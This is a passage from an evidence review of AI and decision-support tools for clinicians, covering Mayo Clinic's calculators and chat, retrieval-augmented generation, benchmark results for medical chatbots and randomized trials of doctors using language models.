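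Both figures are averages of very different results. Individual effects on clinicians' behavior ranged from 0.01 (almost no effect) to 1.67 (a very large one). Chance explains almost none of this variation, so the products, or the ways hospitals introduced them, must have differed a great deal. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the effect a hospital would get from any particular product.

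The studies were also weak. Only five of the 25 studies assigned clinicians at random, and the average quality score was 2.3 out of 6. Ten had a possible conflict of interest, such as funding from the product's maker. The effects were larger in the studies without these conflicts, so the conflicts do not seem to explain the benefit, but the estimates were very uncertain. Two studies, both funded by UpToDate, measured deaths. One found that the risk of death was 0.1 percentage points lower in hospitals with UpToDate, and the other found no clear difference.

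Two of the reviewers' comparisons are more relevant to the design of Mayo's new tool. In one study, clinicians followed antibiotic advice much more often when they chose to look at it than when it appeared automatically. This favors a chat, which waits for a question, although clinicians who choose to look may be more willing to change their minds. In another, clinicians reported changing a patient's care slightly more often when the reference used that patient's details than when it gave general information. The effect was 0.11, and the clinicians had to enter the details themselves.

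Cook and two other members of the review team worked at Mayo. The team searched for studies in February 2017, so all the products were references written by people or programs with fixed rules. The review gives good reason to think that a well-made reference helps, but it cannot show that a language model's version does too.

### How long three heart calculators take

The launch included 22 calculators as well as the chat, and Mayo had previously measured how long such calculators take to use. In *Clinician time used for decision making*, published in 2016, 30 Mayo clinicians used AskMayoExpert's care process models to make three decisions about the same fictional patient, who had diabetes, heart failure and atrial fibrillation. The decisions concerned a blood thinner, cholesterol treatment and an implanted defibrillator, a device that can stop a dangerous heart rhythm with a shock. Each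 involved a different risk calculator. Software recorded the clinicians' time and mouse clicks.

| Calculator | What it estimates | Score alone | Score and decision | Wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHA2DS2-VASc | Stroke risk in atrial fibrillation | 36 seconds, 24 clicks | 85 seconds, 55 clicks | 4 of 30 |
| ASCVD risk calculator | Ten-year risk of disease from clogged arteries, such as a heart attack | 45 seconds, 18 clicks | 110 seconds, 70 clicks | 3 of 30 |
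| Seattle Heart Failure Model | Risk of sudden death in heart failure | 171 seconds, 63 clicks | 347 seconds, 159 clicks | Not graded |

The separate counts add up to seven wrong scores out of 60, although the study's overall total implies eight. None of the errors led to a wrong decision, but this was partly luck. The four clinicians who got the stroke score wrong scored the patient 3 instead of 4, and the threshold for considering a blood thinner was 2. If the true score had been 2, the same one-point error would have put it below the threshold, and the patient might not have received a blood thinner to prevent strokes.

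The researchers used these times to estimate the work for a doctor with 1,000 patients. In Mayo's internal medicine practice, 7.6% of patients had atrial fibrillation, which would be 76 of the 1,000. At 85 seconds per patient, the blood thinner decisions would take 6,460 seconds, or about 1.8 hours. Calculating the score takes 36 seconds per patient, or about 45 minutes of that total. The doctor would spend the other hour or so following the diagram and deciding what to do.

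The same calculation gives about 5.1 hours for the 53 patients with heart failure. For cholesterol it gives about 17 hours, because 56% of the patients had a risk factor that made the decision relevant. The three decisions together take roughly 24 hours, about 10 of which are spent on the scores.

The burden on doctors is lighter than these totals imply, because the decisions are spread across visits and guidelines suggest repeating the cholesterol calculation only every four to six years in people without known heart disease. The totals also depend heavily on who the patients are. In Mayo's family medicine practice, only 1.4% of patients had atrial fibrillation, so the blood thinner decision would take about 20 minutes per 1,000 patients.

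The time needed for each patient is probably the greater obstacle. Eighty-five seconds is nearly a tenth of a 15-minute visit, and the heart failure decision would take more than a third. The study cites earlier research in which fewer than 20% of primary care clinicians routinely calculated their patients' ten-year heart risk.

### Finding the data takes most of the time

The 2016 times are for the best possible case, because the clinicians had everything they needed on a sheet of paper and timing started only after they had read it. In practice, patients' blood pressures and test results are scattered across the record.

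Scheitel and colleagues asked 33 Mayo clinicians to calculate the ASCVD risk score and recommend cholesterol treatment using real patients' records. Each clinician did this for one patient without help and for another with MayoExpertAdvisor, a program Mayo built from its care process models. It was probably a forerunner of the Mayo Expert Decision Advisor that Trisotech describes, judging by its name and purpose.

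MayoExpertAdvisor first collects the patient's data from several computer systems. It takes some data, such as laboratory results, from fixed fields and extracts other facts from doctors' written notes. It then fills in the risk calculator and follows the branches a clinician would follow in the flow diagram, using rules that programmers and clinicians wrote together. The clinician sees the score, the recommended treatment and the data behind them, and can change a value to see how the risk changes.

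The score took 4 minutes 21 seconds on average without the program and 39 seconds with it. The clinicians in the 2016 study needed 45 seconds for the same score when they had the data on paper. The two studies had different participants and patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that finding the data takes most of the time. Some clinicians scrolled through old notes looking for a blood pressure that was in the record's vital signs section.

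The program did not speed up the rest of the task. After they had the score, clinicians took about 47 seconds to choose a treatment without the program and 52 seconds with it. This suggests that they did not simply accept the recommendation at once, which is reassuring, but it also shows that automation saves time on only part of the task.

Accuracy improved even more than speed. With the program, the share of correct scores rose from 61% to 100%, as did the share of correct treatment recommendations. Without it, the most common mistakes were using an old blood pressure reading and misjudging whether the patient was taking treatment for high blood pressure. Some clinicians entered the wrong age or sex. In the 2016 study, where the data was on paper, 90% of the ASCVD scores were right, so searching for the data seems to cause many of the mistakes as well as most of the delay.

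The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used the program's own output as the correct answer, after checking it themselves. Any clinician who copied the score from the screen would be marked correct. The test also included only eight patients, all of whom were getting less than the recommended dose of a cholesterol drug. It could therefore show that the program helps clinicians notice undertreatment, but not how often it recommends a drug to someone who should not have it.

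Scheitel and colleagues estimate that the program would save Mayo's primary care practice 3 hours 45 minutes a day. They multiply the time saved per patient by the 62 patients seen each day who were not on the best cholesterol treatment. But the practice would save that much only if clinicians otherwise worked out the score for all 62, and just 15% of the participants said they always do. In practice, the program might save little time but lead to many more patients having a score, which could be more valuable.

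### What the new calculators could save

It is still unclear whether the 22 new calculators take their data from the patient's record, and the time they save depends largely on this. If they do, clinicians could avoid searching for the data and typing it in. For the 76 patients with atrial fibrillation, this would save up to 45 minutes of calculation, plus the time spent looking for the data, which the 2016 study did not count. Clinicians would still need to check that the data is correct and current, because a calculator could fill in an old blood pressure reading, just as a hurried doctor might.

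If clinicians had to type or dictate the data, they would save much less time. They wouldn't have to open another program, because the calculator is inside the record, and speaking may be quicker than clicking. But they would still have to find the latest blood pressure and check the medication list, which took most of the time and was where the most common errors arose.

In either case, doctors still have to decide about blood thinners. The hour that the 2016 study leaves for this is probably too low, because participants did not have to work out the risk of bleeding. Doctors also have to talk to the patient. The study cites earlier research in which a full discussion of blood thinners for atrial fibrillation took a median of 31 minutes, so saving 36 seconds on the score is a minor gain by comparison.

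Mayo's own clinicians may gain less from the new tool than clinicians elsewhere. By 2016, Mayo was already calculating the stroke and ASCVD scores automatically for its primary care patients. If its current record system still does so, the new tool adds little for those two scores. A hospital where doctors enter the data by hand could gain far more if the tool can read its records.

### A trial of automatic advice at Mayo

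Mayo has also tested whether automatic advice changes the treatment patients get. *Computerized Advisory Decision Support for Cardiovascular Diseases in Primary Care* (McKie, Kor and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial that Mayo ran in primary care in 2016. The trial covered heart failure, atrial fibrillation and high cholesterol, the same three conditions as the timing study.

Twenty care teams, with 109 clinicians in total, were randomly assigned to have access to the system or not. The system checked each patient's record and displayed an alert if the treatment differed from the guidelines. Clicking the alert showed the difference and the recommended treatment. Both groups worked during the same months, so a hospital-wide change would have affected both, which avoids the main weakness of the febrile neutropenia project.

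The system helped with heart failure, where the odds that a patient received the recommended treatment were 7.6 times as high in the teams that had it. However, the data fit anything from a small improvement to a very large one. There was no clear effect for atrial fibrillation or cholesterol. The atrial fibrillation estimate was so uncertain that the trial could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. The cholesterol result is more informative, and it is disappointing after the simulation, in which correct recommendations rose from 61% to 100%.

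One likely reason is that clinicians rarely used the system. Overall use was 19%, and clinicians who had access did not rate themselves as more efficient. In the earlier focus groups, a doctor had imagined a button next to an unfamiliar laboratory result that would open the right AskMayoExpert page, and said "I'd click it every time". The alerts in the trial were also one click away, but clinicians usually did not use them.

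## Tests of AI answers to clinical questions

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its accuracy needs separate testing even if it draws on pages that Mayo's specialists have approved. There seem to be no published tests of Mayo's chat or published descriptions of its design. The closest evidence comes from tests of other systems, many of which use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

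Suppose a doctor asks what dose of a blood thinner to give an 80-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys. Under the hospital's guidance, patients get half the usual dose if they meet at least two of three criteria: they are 80 or older, weigh 60 kg or less, or have a high level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. She meets at least the first two, so the right answer is half the usual dose.

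The software has to split the documents into passages short enough to search before anyone can ask a question. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, split two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed neck arteries, into 770 passages of up to 1,024 characters. Splitting a document in the wrong place can lead to wrong answers. For example, a guideline might call for half the dose when a patient meets at least two of three conditions. If "at least two of" ends up in one passage and the conditions in the next, a system that finds only the second passage may halve the dose for someone who meets only one condition. Splitting can also make tables unreadable.

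Next, the software builds an index. One common method uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the doctor's question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a list too, and the software looks for the passages whose lists are most like it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

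Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in list a. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Lists used in practice have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Keyword search, an older method, favors passages containing the question's rarer words. Vach and colleagues compared it with embedding models on 384 questions. Keyword search ranked the right passage in the top five for 82.0% of questions, and the best embedding model did so for 78.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

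Either method can miss the right passage. Keyword search may miss a passage about "renal impairment" if the doctor typed "failing kidneys". An embedding search may return the dosing rule for a different blood thinner because the two rules are close in meaning. The system that Vach and colleagues tested confused surgery with stenting, two treatments for a narrowed neck artery.

The search can also return an outdated passage, because it selects passages by similarity, regardless of age. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested citations using a collection that held both a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. A question about cholesterol drugs could match either one. They did not test how often this causes mistakes, but the risk is relevant to any tool that adds documents every day, as Mayo's does, and someone also has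 to remove or label the old ones.

The software then gives the language model the question, the best passages (often five), and an instruction to answer from them. The model can still add claims that are not in the passages. For example, it might correctly advise halving the woman's dose but add that she needs no further kidney tests, which is not in the guidance. It can also misread the passages. In the German study, some models had the right passage about an operation to relieve brain swelling after a stroke but got the age limits wrong.

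Last, the model attaches citations. A cited passage may be real but support only part of the sentence. For instance, it might give the reduced dose but not the rule about who should get it.

Vach and colleagues looked for the cause of 50 wrong answers that four models gave to questions about the guidelines. The search had failed in 40 cases, the model had misused a good passage in eight, and the question was unclear in two. The models date from 2024. Newer ones probably misread passages less often, but they still can't use a passage that the search didn't return.

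### Answers with and without retrieval

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They asked five language models 50 questions about mouth cancer, first without help and then with passages from the German guideline on the disease. Since they compared each model with itself, the results do not depend on one model being better than another. Their retrieval system combined keyword and embedding search, used another model to reorder the 20 best passages, and gave the top five to the model being tested.

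An AI judge that did not know how each answer was produced found false or invented content in 42% of the answers produced without the guideline and 4% of those produced with it. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, with the largest gains in the weaker models. For the two strongest, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, but the share of GPT-5's answers with false content still fell from 28% to 4%. For a strong model, the main benefit of retrieval may be fewer invented details.

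The test favored retrieval because the researchers took both the questions and the correct answers from the guideline being searched. The search found the right section for 92% of the questions. DeepSeek scored 4.44 out of 5 when it relied on the search. When the researchers gave it the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 with no false content.

Three surgeons also rated the answers. The researchers removed the citations so that the surgeons would not know which answers had used the guideline, but the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expected of retrieval. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the AI judge and the search records. However, they had checked the judge against the same surgeons, so it could share their bias. The fall in false content is probably too large for bias to explain all of it. False content also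 fell with 25 new questions (from 32% to 1%) and with 20 questions on a second guideline (from 40% to 4%).

An earlier study, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Retrieval lowered the factual accuracy of answers by up to 6% and their completeness by up to 5%. Eighteen medical experts checked every stage of the process for 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Only 22% of the passages the search returned were relevant, and each set of 16 passages covered a third of the facts a good answer needed. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages, and most of the passages it cited were irrelevant.

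The difference probably comes mainly from the documents. Vollmer and colleagues searched one 156-page guideline on the subject of the questions, while Kim and colleagues searched research papers, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. In such a large collection, many passages resemble the question without answering it. Kim and colleagues also used older models. Two simple changes, filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question before searching, together raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1, by 12% on one set of exam questions.

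The collection that Mayo's chat searches falls between those used in the two studies. The chat covers more than 35 specialties and cites journal papers, so its collection must be far broader than one guideline. But if specialists wrote much of it for clinicians, it should contain fewer distractions than Wikipedia. Search quality matters a great deal in either case, and a demonstration with a few well-chosen questions would reveal little about it.

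### Whether citations support the answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reader could check an answer without opening the source. They gave 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes to 14 models, along with relevant sections of four US guidelines. The models had to back every medical claim with a word-for-word quote. Software checked whether each quote was real, and an AI judge decided whether it supported the whole claim.

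Most models quoted accurately. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The share of claims fully supported was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5-mini, the highest of any model tested.

The 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims that its quotes did not fully support were not necessarily false. Nearly all its quotes supported at least part of the claim. Often the model had quoted too little, for example giving the dose but not which patients should get it. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotes, they could fully support 85.1% of the model's claims. The remaining 15% or so are more worrying because some of their detail may have come from the model's memory.

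Some smaller models failed at an earlier stage. Almost a third of the quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5 did not match the source. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore make its citations worse, even if its documents stay the same.

It is unclear whether Mayo's chat shows the relevant sentence from each paper it cites or only the reference.

### Harmful advice and omissions

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded AI advice by the harm it could cause. Counting right and wrong answers would give a misspelled gene the same weight as a missed heart attack. The researchers started with 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug. They judged whether each action was appropriate and how badly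 a mistake could harm the patient.

One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had reacted severely to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four medical products. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any of the systems, but few doctors would do nothing.

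More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an important test. Omissions are hard for a clinician to catch because the answer still looks complete, whereas a strange drug may stand out.

The grading probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. An AI grader compared each answer with the physicians' list, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. However, an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

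An older test used questions from patients, who are less likely than clinicians to spot a mistake. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports that 5% to 13% of the answers from four general chatbots were unsafe. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have long since surpassed.

### Medical products and general chatbots

In the study by Wu and colleagues, the four medical chatbots, all of which use retrieval, gave better answers than the general ones. They had the lowest rates of severe error and were less sensitive to details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated illness in the patient's history, although every system did worse when the researchers changed such details.

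One of the products appears to be from AMBOSS, a medical reference company. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that AMBOSS ranked first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. But the researchers found no statistically significant differences among the four, so the ranking is not a sound basis for a hospital to choose between them.

The products may also perform worse in the form doctors use. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests by connecting directly to the systems' software. When they typed some cases into the products by hand, every product tested both ways scored lower. The two rounds took place at slightly different times, which could explain some of the difference. A hospital considering Mayo's tool would still do better to test it inside its own record system than to rely on figures from a direct connection.

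In another study, reported by Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, researchers at NYU Langone found that the general chatbots GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI product. Because the general models might have seen the answers to the standard test questions in training, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and had physicians grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, suggested that the general models had an advantage on these questions because they write more fluently.

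OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stood by their work. A later study put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who graded the answers. Spichak also quotes Ghassemi as saying there is too little evidence that any of these systems improve patients' health.

These studies tested the systems on different tasks. Wu and colleagues looked for complete plans for difficult cases and penalized omissions heavily. The NYU researchers used exam questions and physicians' opinions of shorter answers. A medical product may be better at one task and a general model at another, and both kinds change every few months. Mayo's name and documents therefore don't guarantee that its chat gives better answers than the general chatbot a doctor may already use.

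In a small test reported in *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions*, Krump, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) asked eight commercial tools, including OpenEvidence, Consensus and Elicit, twelve questions about treatments, causes and prognosis. ChatGPT wrote the questions and then listed the key medical points in all the answers. The tools did not differ significantly in how many of the essential points they covered, and no tool consistently covered everything.

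With only twelve questions, the test could have missed all but large differences between the tools. A more basic weakness is that the list of key points came from the answers themselves, so a point that all eight tools missed could not count against any of them. Krump and colleagues also measured what the answers covered but not whether it was correct.

### Language models and medical calculation

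Mayo's tool includes 22 calculators, but it is unclear whether the language model works out the scores itself or passes the inputs to an ordinary program.

A standard formula for kidney function, Cockcroft-Gault, shows the difference. For men, it multiplies 140 minus the patient's age by the patient's weight in kilograms, and divides the result by 72 times the creatinine level. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, give the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4:

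(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 milliliters per minute

A model that calculates this alone has to supply the formula, find the three values in the notes, choose the right weight (some versions of the formula adjust it for heavier patients) and do the arithmetic. An error at any step gives a wrong number that looks as precise as the right one. With a separate program, the model only has to find the values, and the doctor can see which inputs the program used.

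The standard test of medical calculation is MedCalc-Bench, from 2024. It has 1,100 questions based on patients' notes, 20 for each of 55 calculators, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Models scored poorly at first. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which the best model without special help scored only 34.8%. It also makes the fair objection that the test mostly rewards memorizing formulas, which doctors don't need to do.

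Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version of the test. They had GPT-5.5 look up each calculator's rules and write a program to apply them, and they trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to pick out the inputs. The table compares their method with others.

| Method | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Qwen3-8B | 14.0% |
| Question with one worked example | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% |
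| Extra training, no separate program | Qwen3-8B | 69.5% |
| Model writes and runs its own code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% |
| Trained model finds inputs, program calculates | Qwen3-8B, with programs by GPT-5.5 | 86.7% |

The separate programs raised the small model's score by 17 percentage points. Larger models seem to need them less. Zhong and colleagues cite results of 82.0% and 85.5% for two larger models that were given the formula but not the programs, although the higher figure comes from only part of the test. Arithmetic may therefore no longer be the main difficulty for large models.

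Finding the inputs is harder. The best system still got 146 of the 1,100 answers wrong, and in 80 of those cases the small model had picked out a wrong input. One patient's notes listed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but did not mention high cholesterol. The model recorded that he did not have it, so his score on a scale for patients with chest pain was 4 instead of 5. A doctor would probably have inferred high cholesterol from the drug, but might have missed the mistake when glancing at a score of 4.

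The other 66 errors came from the programs or from details such as rounding and date formats. One program, which converted doses between steroids, searched for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the first word is part of the second, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. A bug in a fixed program is dangerous because it produces the wrong answer every time, but this also makes the bug easier to find and fix.

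Mayo could avoid most errors of this second type if its staff wrote and checked the 22 programs. Without those 66 errors, the system in the study would have scored about 93%. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the small model had trained on thousands of notes for the same 55 calculators, and Mayo's list may include other calculators.

Real requests are also less clear than those in MedCalc-Bench, where each question asks for a particular score. A doctor might ask only whether a patient with chest pain can go home. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) points out that one patient may need several calculators and that the doctor may not name any of them. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) reports a test with vague requests and a database of records that the model had to search. Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model when the test came out in January, got 33.9% of the calculations right. Some models tried to work out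 the answer themselves instead of using the calculators available to them. Newer models would probably do better, but this result is far below the 86% on clearly worded questions.

### What tests with prepared questions leave out

Most of these tests assume that the answer is in the documents. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model write their questions from sections of the guidelines, and Vollmer and colleagues also worked from a guideline. Neither test shows whether a system tells the user when its documents don't cover a subject. This could matter for Mayo's chat, because doctors in Mayo's focus groups complained of gaps in AskMayoExpert.

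Patients' records are also less complete than test cases. Wu and colleagues chose cases with enough detail for a specialist to give advice, and they added missing information. In a clinic, a detail such as a recent kidney test may be missing, and the best response might be to ask for it. Most of these tests grade a single reply, so a system that asked a sensible question first could score worse than one that guessed.

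Doctors also word questions badly, especially when rushed. One question in the German study was "In which cases is dual platelet inhibition advisable?" Dual platelet inhibition means giving two drugs that prevent clots. The question did not specify a disease, and the answer after a stroke differs from the answer after a stent is inserted. The researchers blamed the resulting wrong answer on the question, but such an answer could still harm a patient.

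The tests grade the software's answers but not how doctors use them, which is what affects patients. A doctor may catch a wrong dose, or may accept it because the rest of the answer was good. When Wu and colleagues gave doctors an AI assistant for the same kind of cases, the doctors often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

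## Experiments with clinicians on written cases

In a written-case study, researchers give clinicians descriptions of patients and let a randomly chosen half of the clinicians use an AI system. Experts then score all the answers without knowing which clinicians had access to the AI.

There seem to be no published studies of this kind on Mayo's chat. The existing trials used general chatbots or research systems, so their scores are a poor guide to how Mayo's tool would perform. Their findings on how doctors treat a machine's advice are more likely to apply. Written cases are easier than real ones, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and left out most of the irrelevant details.

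### The 2024 trial with GPT-4

Many later trials followed the design of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 US doctors, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4, then a leading model.

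The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. The researchers also replaced phrases that would give the answer away. For example, they described "livedo reticularis" as a purple, red, lacy rash. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests. They could therefore earn points for sound reasoning even if their final diagnosis was wrong.

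Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the data are consistent with anything from a small harm to a moderate benefit. The doctors with GPT-4 were not clearly faster either. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the same cases directly.

GPT-4's score of 92% is uncertain because it comes from only three runs on six cases, and its lead over the doctors who worked without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The scoring may also favor a chatbot, which can easily list findings for and against a diagnosis. Still, a doctor who copied GPT-4's answers would probably have scored higher than most of the participants.

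### Later trials mostly found a benefit

Treatment decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan shows a 2 cm lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be better for one who does not have long to live. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to make such decisions in five cases, revealing the information in stages.

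This time GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points. However, they took about two minutes longer per case, a substantial addition to a 15-minute visit. The graders did not deduct points for wrong answers, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit to 3.7 points. The share of answers that could have caused severe harm was almost the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

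It is tempting to conclude that chatbots help more with treatment than with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, warns against this, because the two trials also differed in their scoring and in how doctors received the information. Three later trials found clear benefits for diagnosis:

- Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested GPT-4o with 58 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI.
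- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and scoring as the 2024 trial. They gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 with instructions to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed.
- Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 on ten difficult kidney cases. Most of the 97 participants were kidney specialists in France. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

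| Trial | Model | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) | 43.7% |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) | About 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI before doctor | Customized GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | 87% |
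| Everett and colleagues, AI after doctor | Customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | Odds of a correct answer 2.8 times as high (1.5 to 5.2) | 77.1% |

The effects depend heavily on what the comparison group could consult. In the kidney trial, the doctors without GPT-5 had no reference material, so the gain of about 20 points came partly from having any help at all. A hospital that already pays for UpToDate can expect a smaller gain from adding a chatbot.

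How well clinicians do without AI also seems to affect how much they gain from it. The doctors in Pakistan scored low without AI and gained the most. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of students' top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. For a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Mayo's tool might therefore help a small hospital with few specialists more than it helps Mayo itself. But the benefit in the kidney trial did not clearly vary with the doctors' specialty or experience, although the trial was too small to rule out such differences.

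*AI Consilium* (2026) cites two pooled analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis than clinicians without one. It also warns that trials with disappointing results may be missing from the literature, which would make the average too favorable.

### Why doctors score lower than the model they use

In three of the five trials in the table, doctors using the AI scored well below the AI alone. One possible reason is that doctors give it too little information about the case. When the researchers in the 2024 trial tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it the entire case and instructions they had refined beforehand. A doctor who treats the chat as a search box might type only "causes of a purple, lacy rash" and get a general list, because the query leaves out the patient's other symptoms and blood tests.

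Goh and colleagues proposed teaching doctors to write better questions or building good instructions into the software, but they did not measure why the doctors gained so little. The doctors may have written poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but both explanations are still only hypotheses, as *Augmentation or erosion*, another 2026 review, points out.

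The kidney trial gives the best evidence on this because the doctors did not have to ask GPT-5 anything. They gave their own answer and then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors switched to a correct answer in 85 and stayed wrong in 93. Poor questions cannot explain those 93 errors, so rejected advice must be a large part of the problem.

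*RareLens* (2026), a study of an AI system for rare diseases, reports complete success in 0.8% of cases for doctors alone, 10.0% for doctors with the system and 21.3% for the system alone. Doctors did much better with the system but still succeeded less than half as often as it did alone. A doctor who has never seen a disease has little basis for judging whether an AI system is right to suggest it, and general distrust may also play a part. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people overrode advice from algorithms even after learning that it was more accurate than their own judgment. Highly trained experts, including doctors, did so most often.

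The same problem appeared before today's chatbots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with simpler systems that sorted things into categories. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The doctors in the Pakistani trial outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases, so these experiments do not show that a hospital should leave the decision to the software. According to LUMS, the university where Qazi works, the cases where the doctors did better involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seems to have missed.

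In the skin disease study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They then showed the doctors the answers of CORA, a research system that uses retrieval and displays the passages behind each answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, and that a doctor who always knew whether to trust CORA or their own judgment would have scored 94%, because the doctor and CORA were both wrong on only 6% of the answers.

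Better models may not close the gap. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations behind the best models of late 2026, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a weaker model that a hospital can run on its own computers. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, CORA scored 62.2% with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. A newer model should give doctors more correct advice, but the advice helps only if they accept it. Doctors in the kidney trial scored about 20 points below GPT-5, a larger gap than the one between doctors and GPT-4 in the 2024 trial.

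### Changing the training or the order of work

Both groups of doctors in the Pakistani trial took a 20-hour course on how to question a chatbot and recognize its mistakes. The trial therefore measured what GPT-4o adds for trained doctors. Testing the training itself would require a group without it, though other researchers have cited the doctors' large gain as support for training. Even after the course, the doctors with GPT-4o scored 11.5 points below the model alone.

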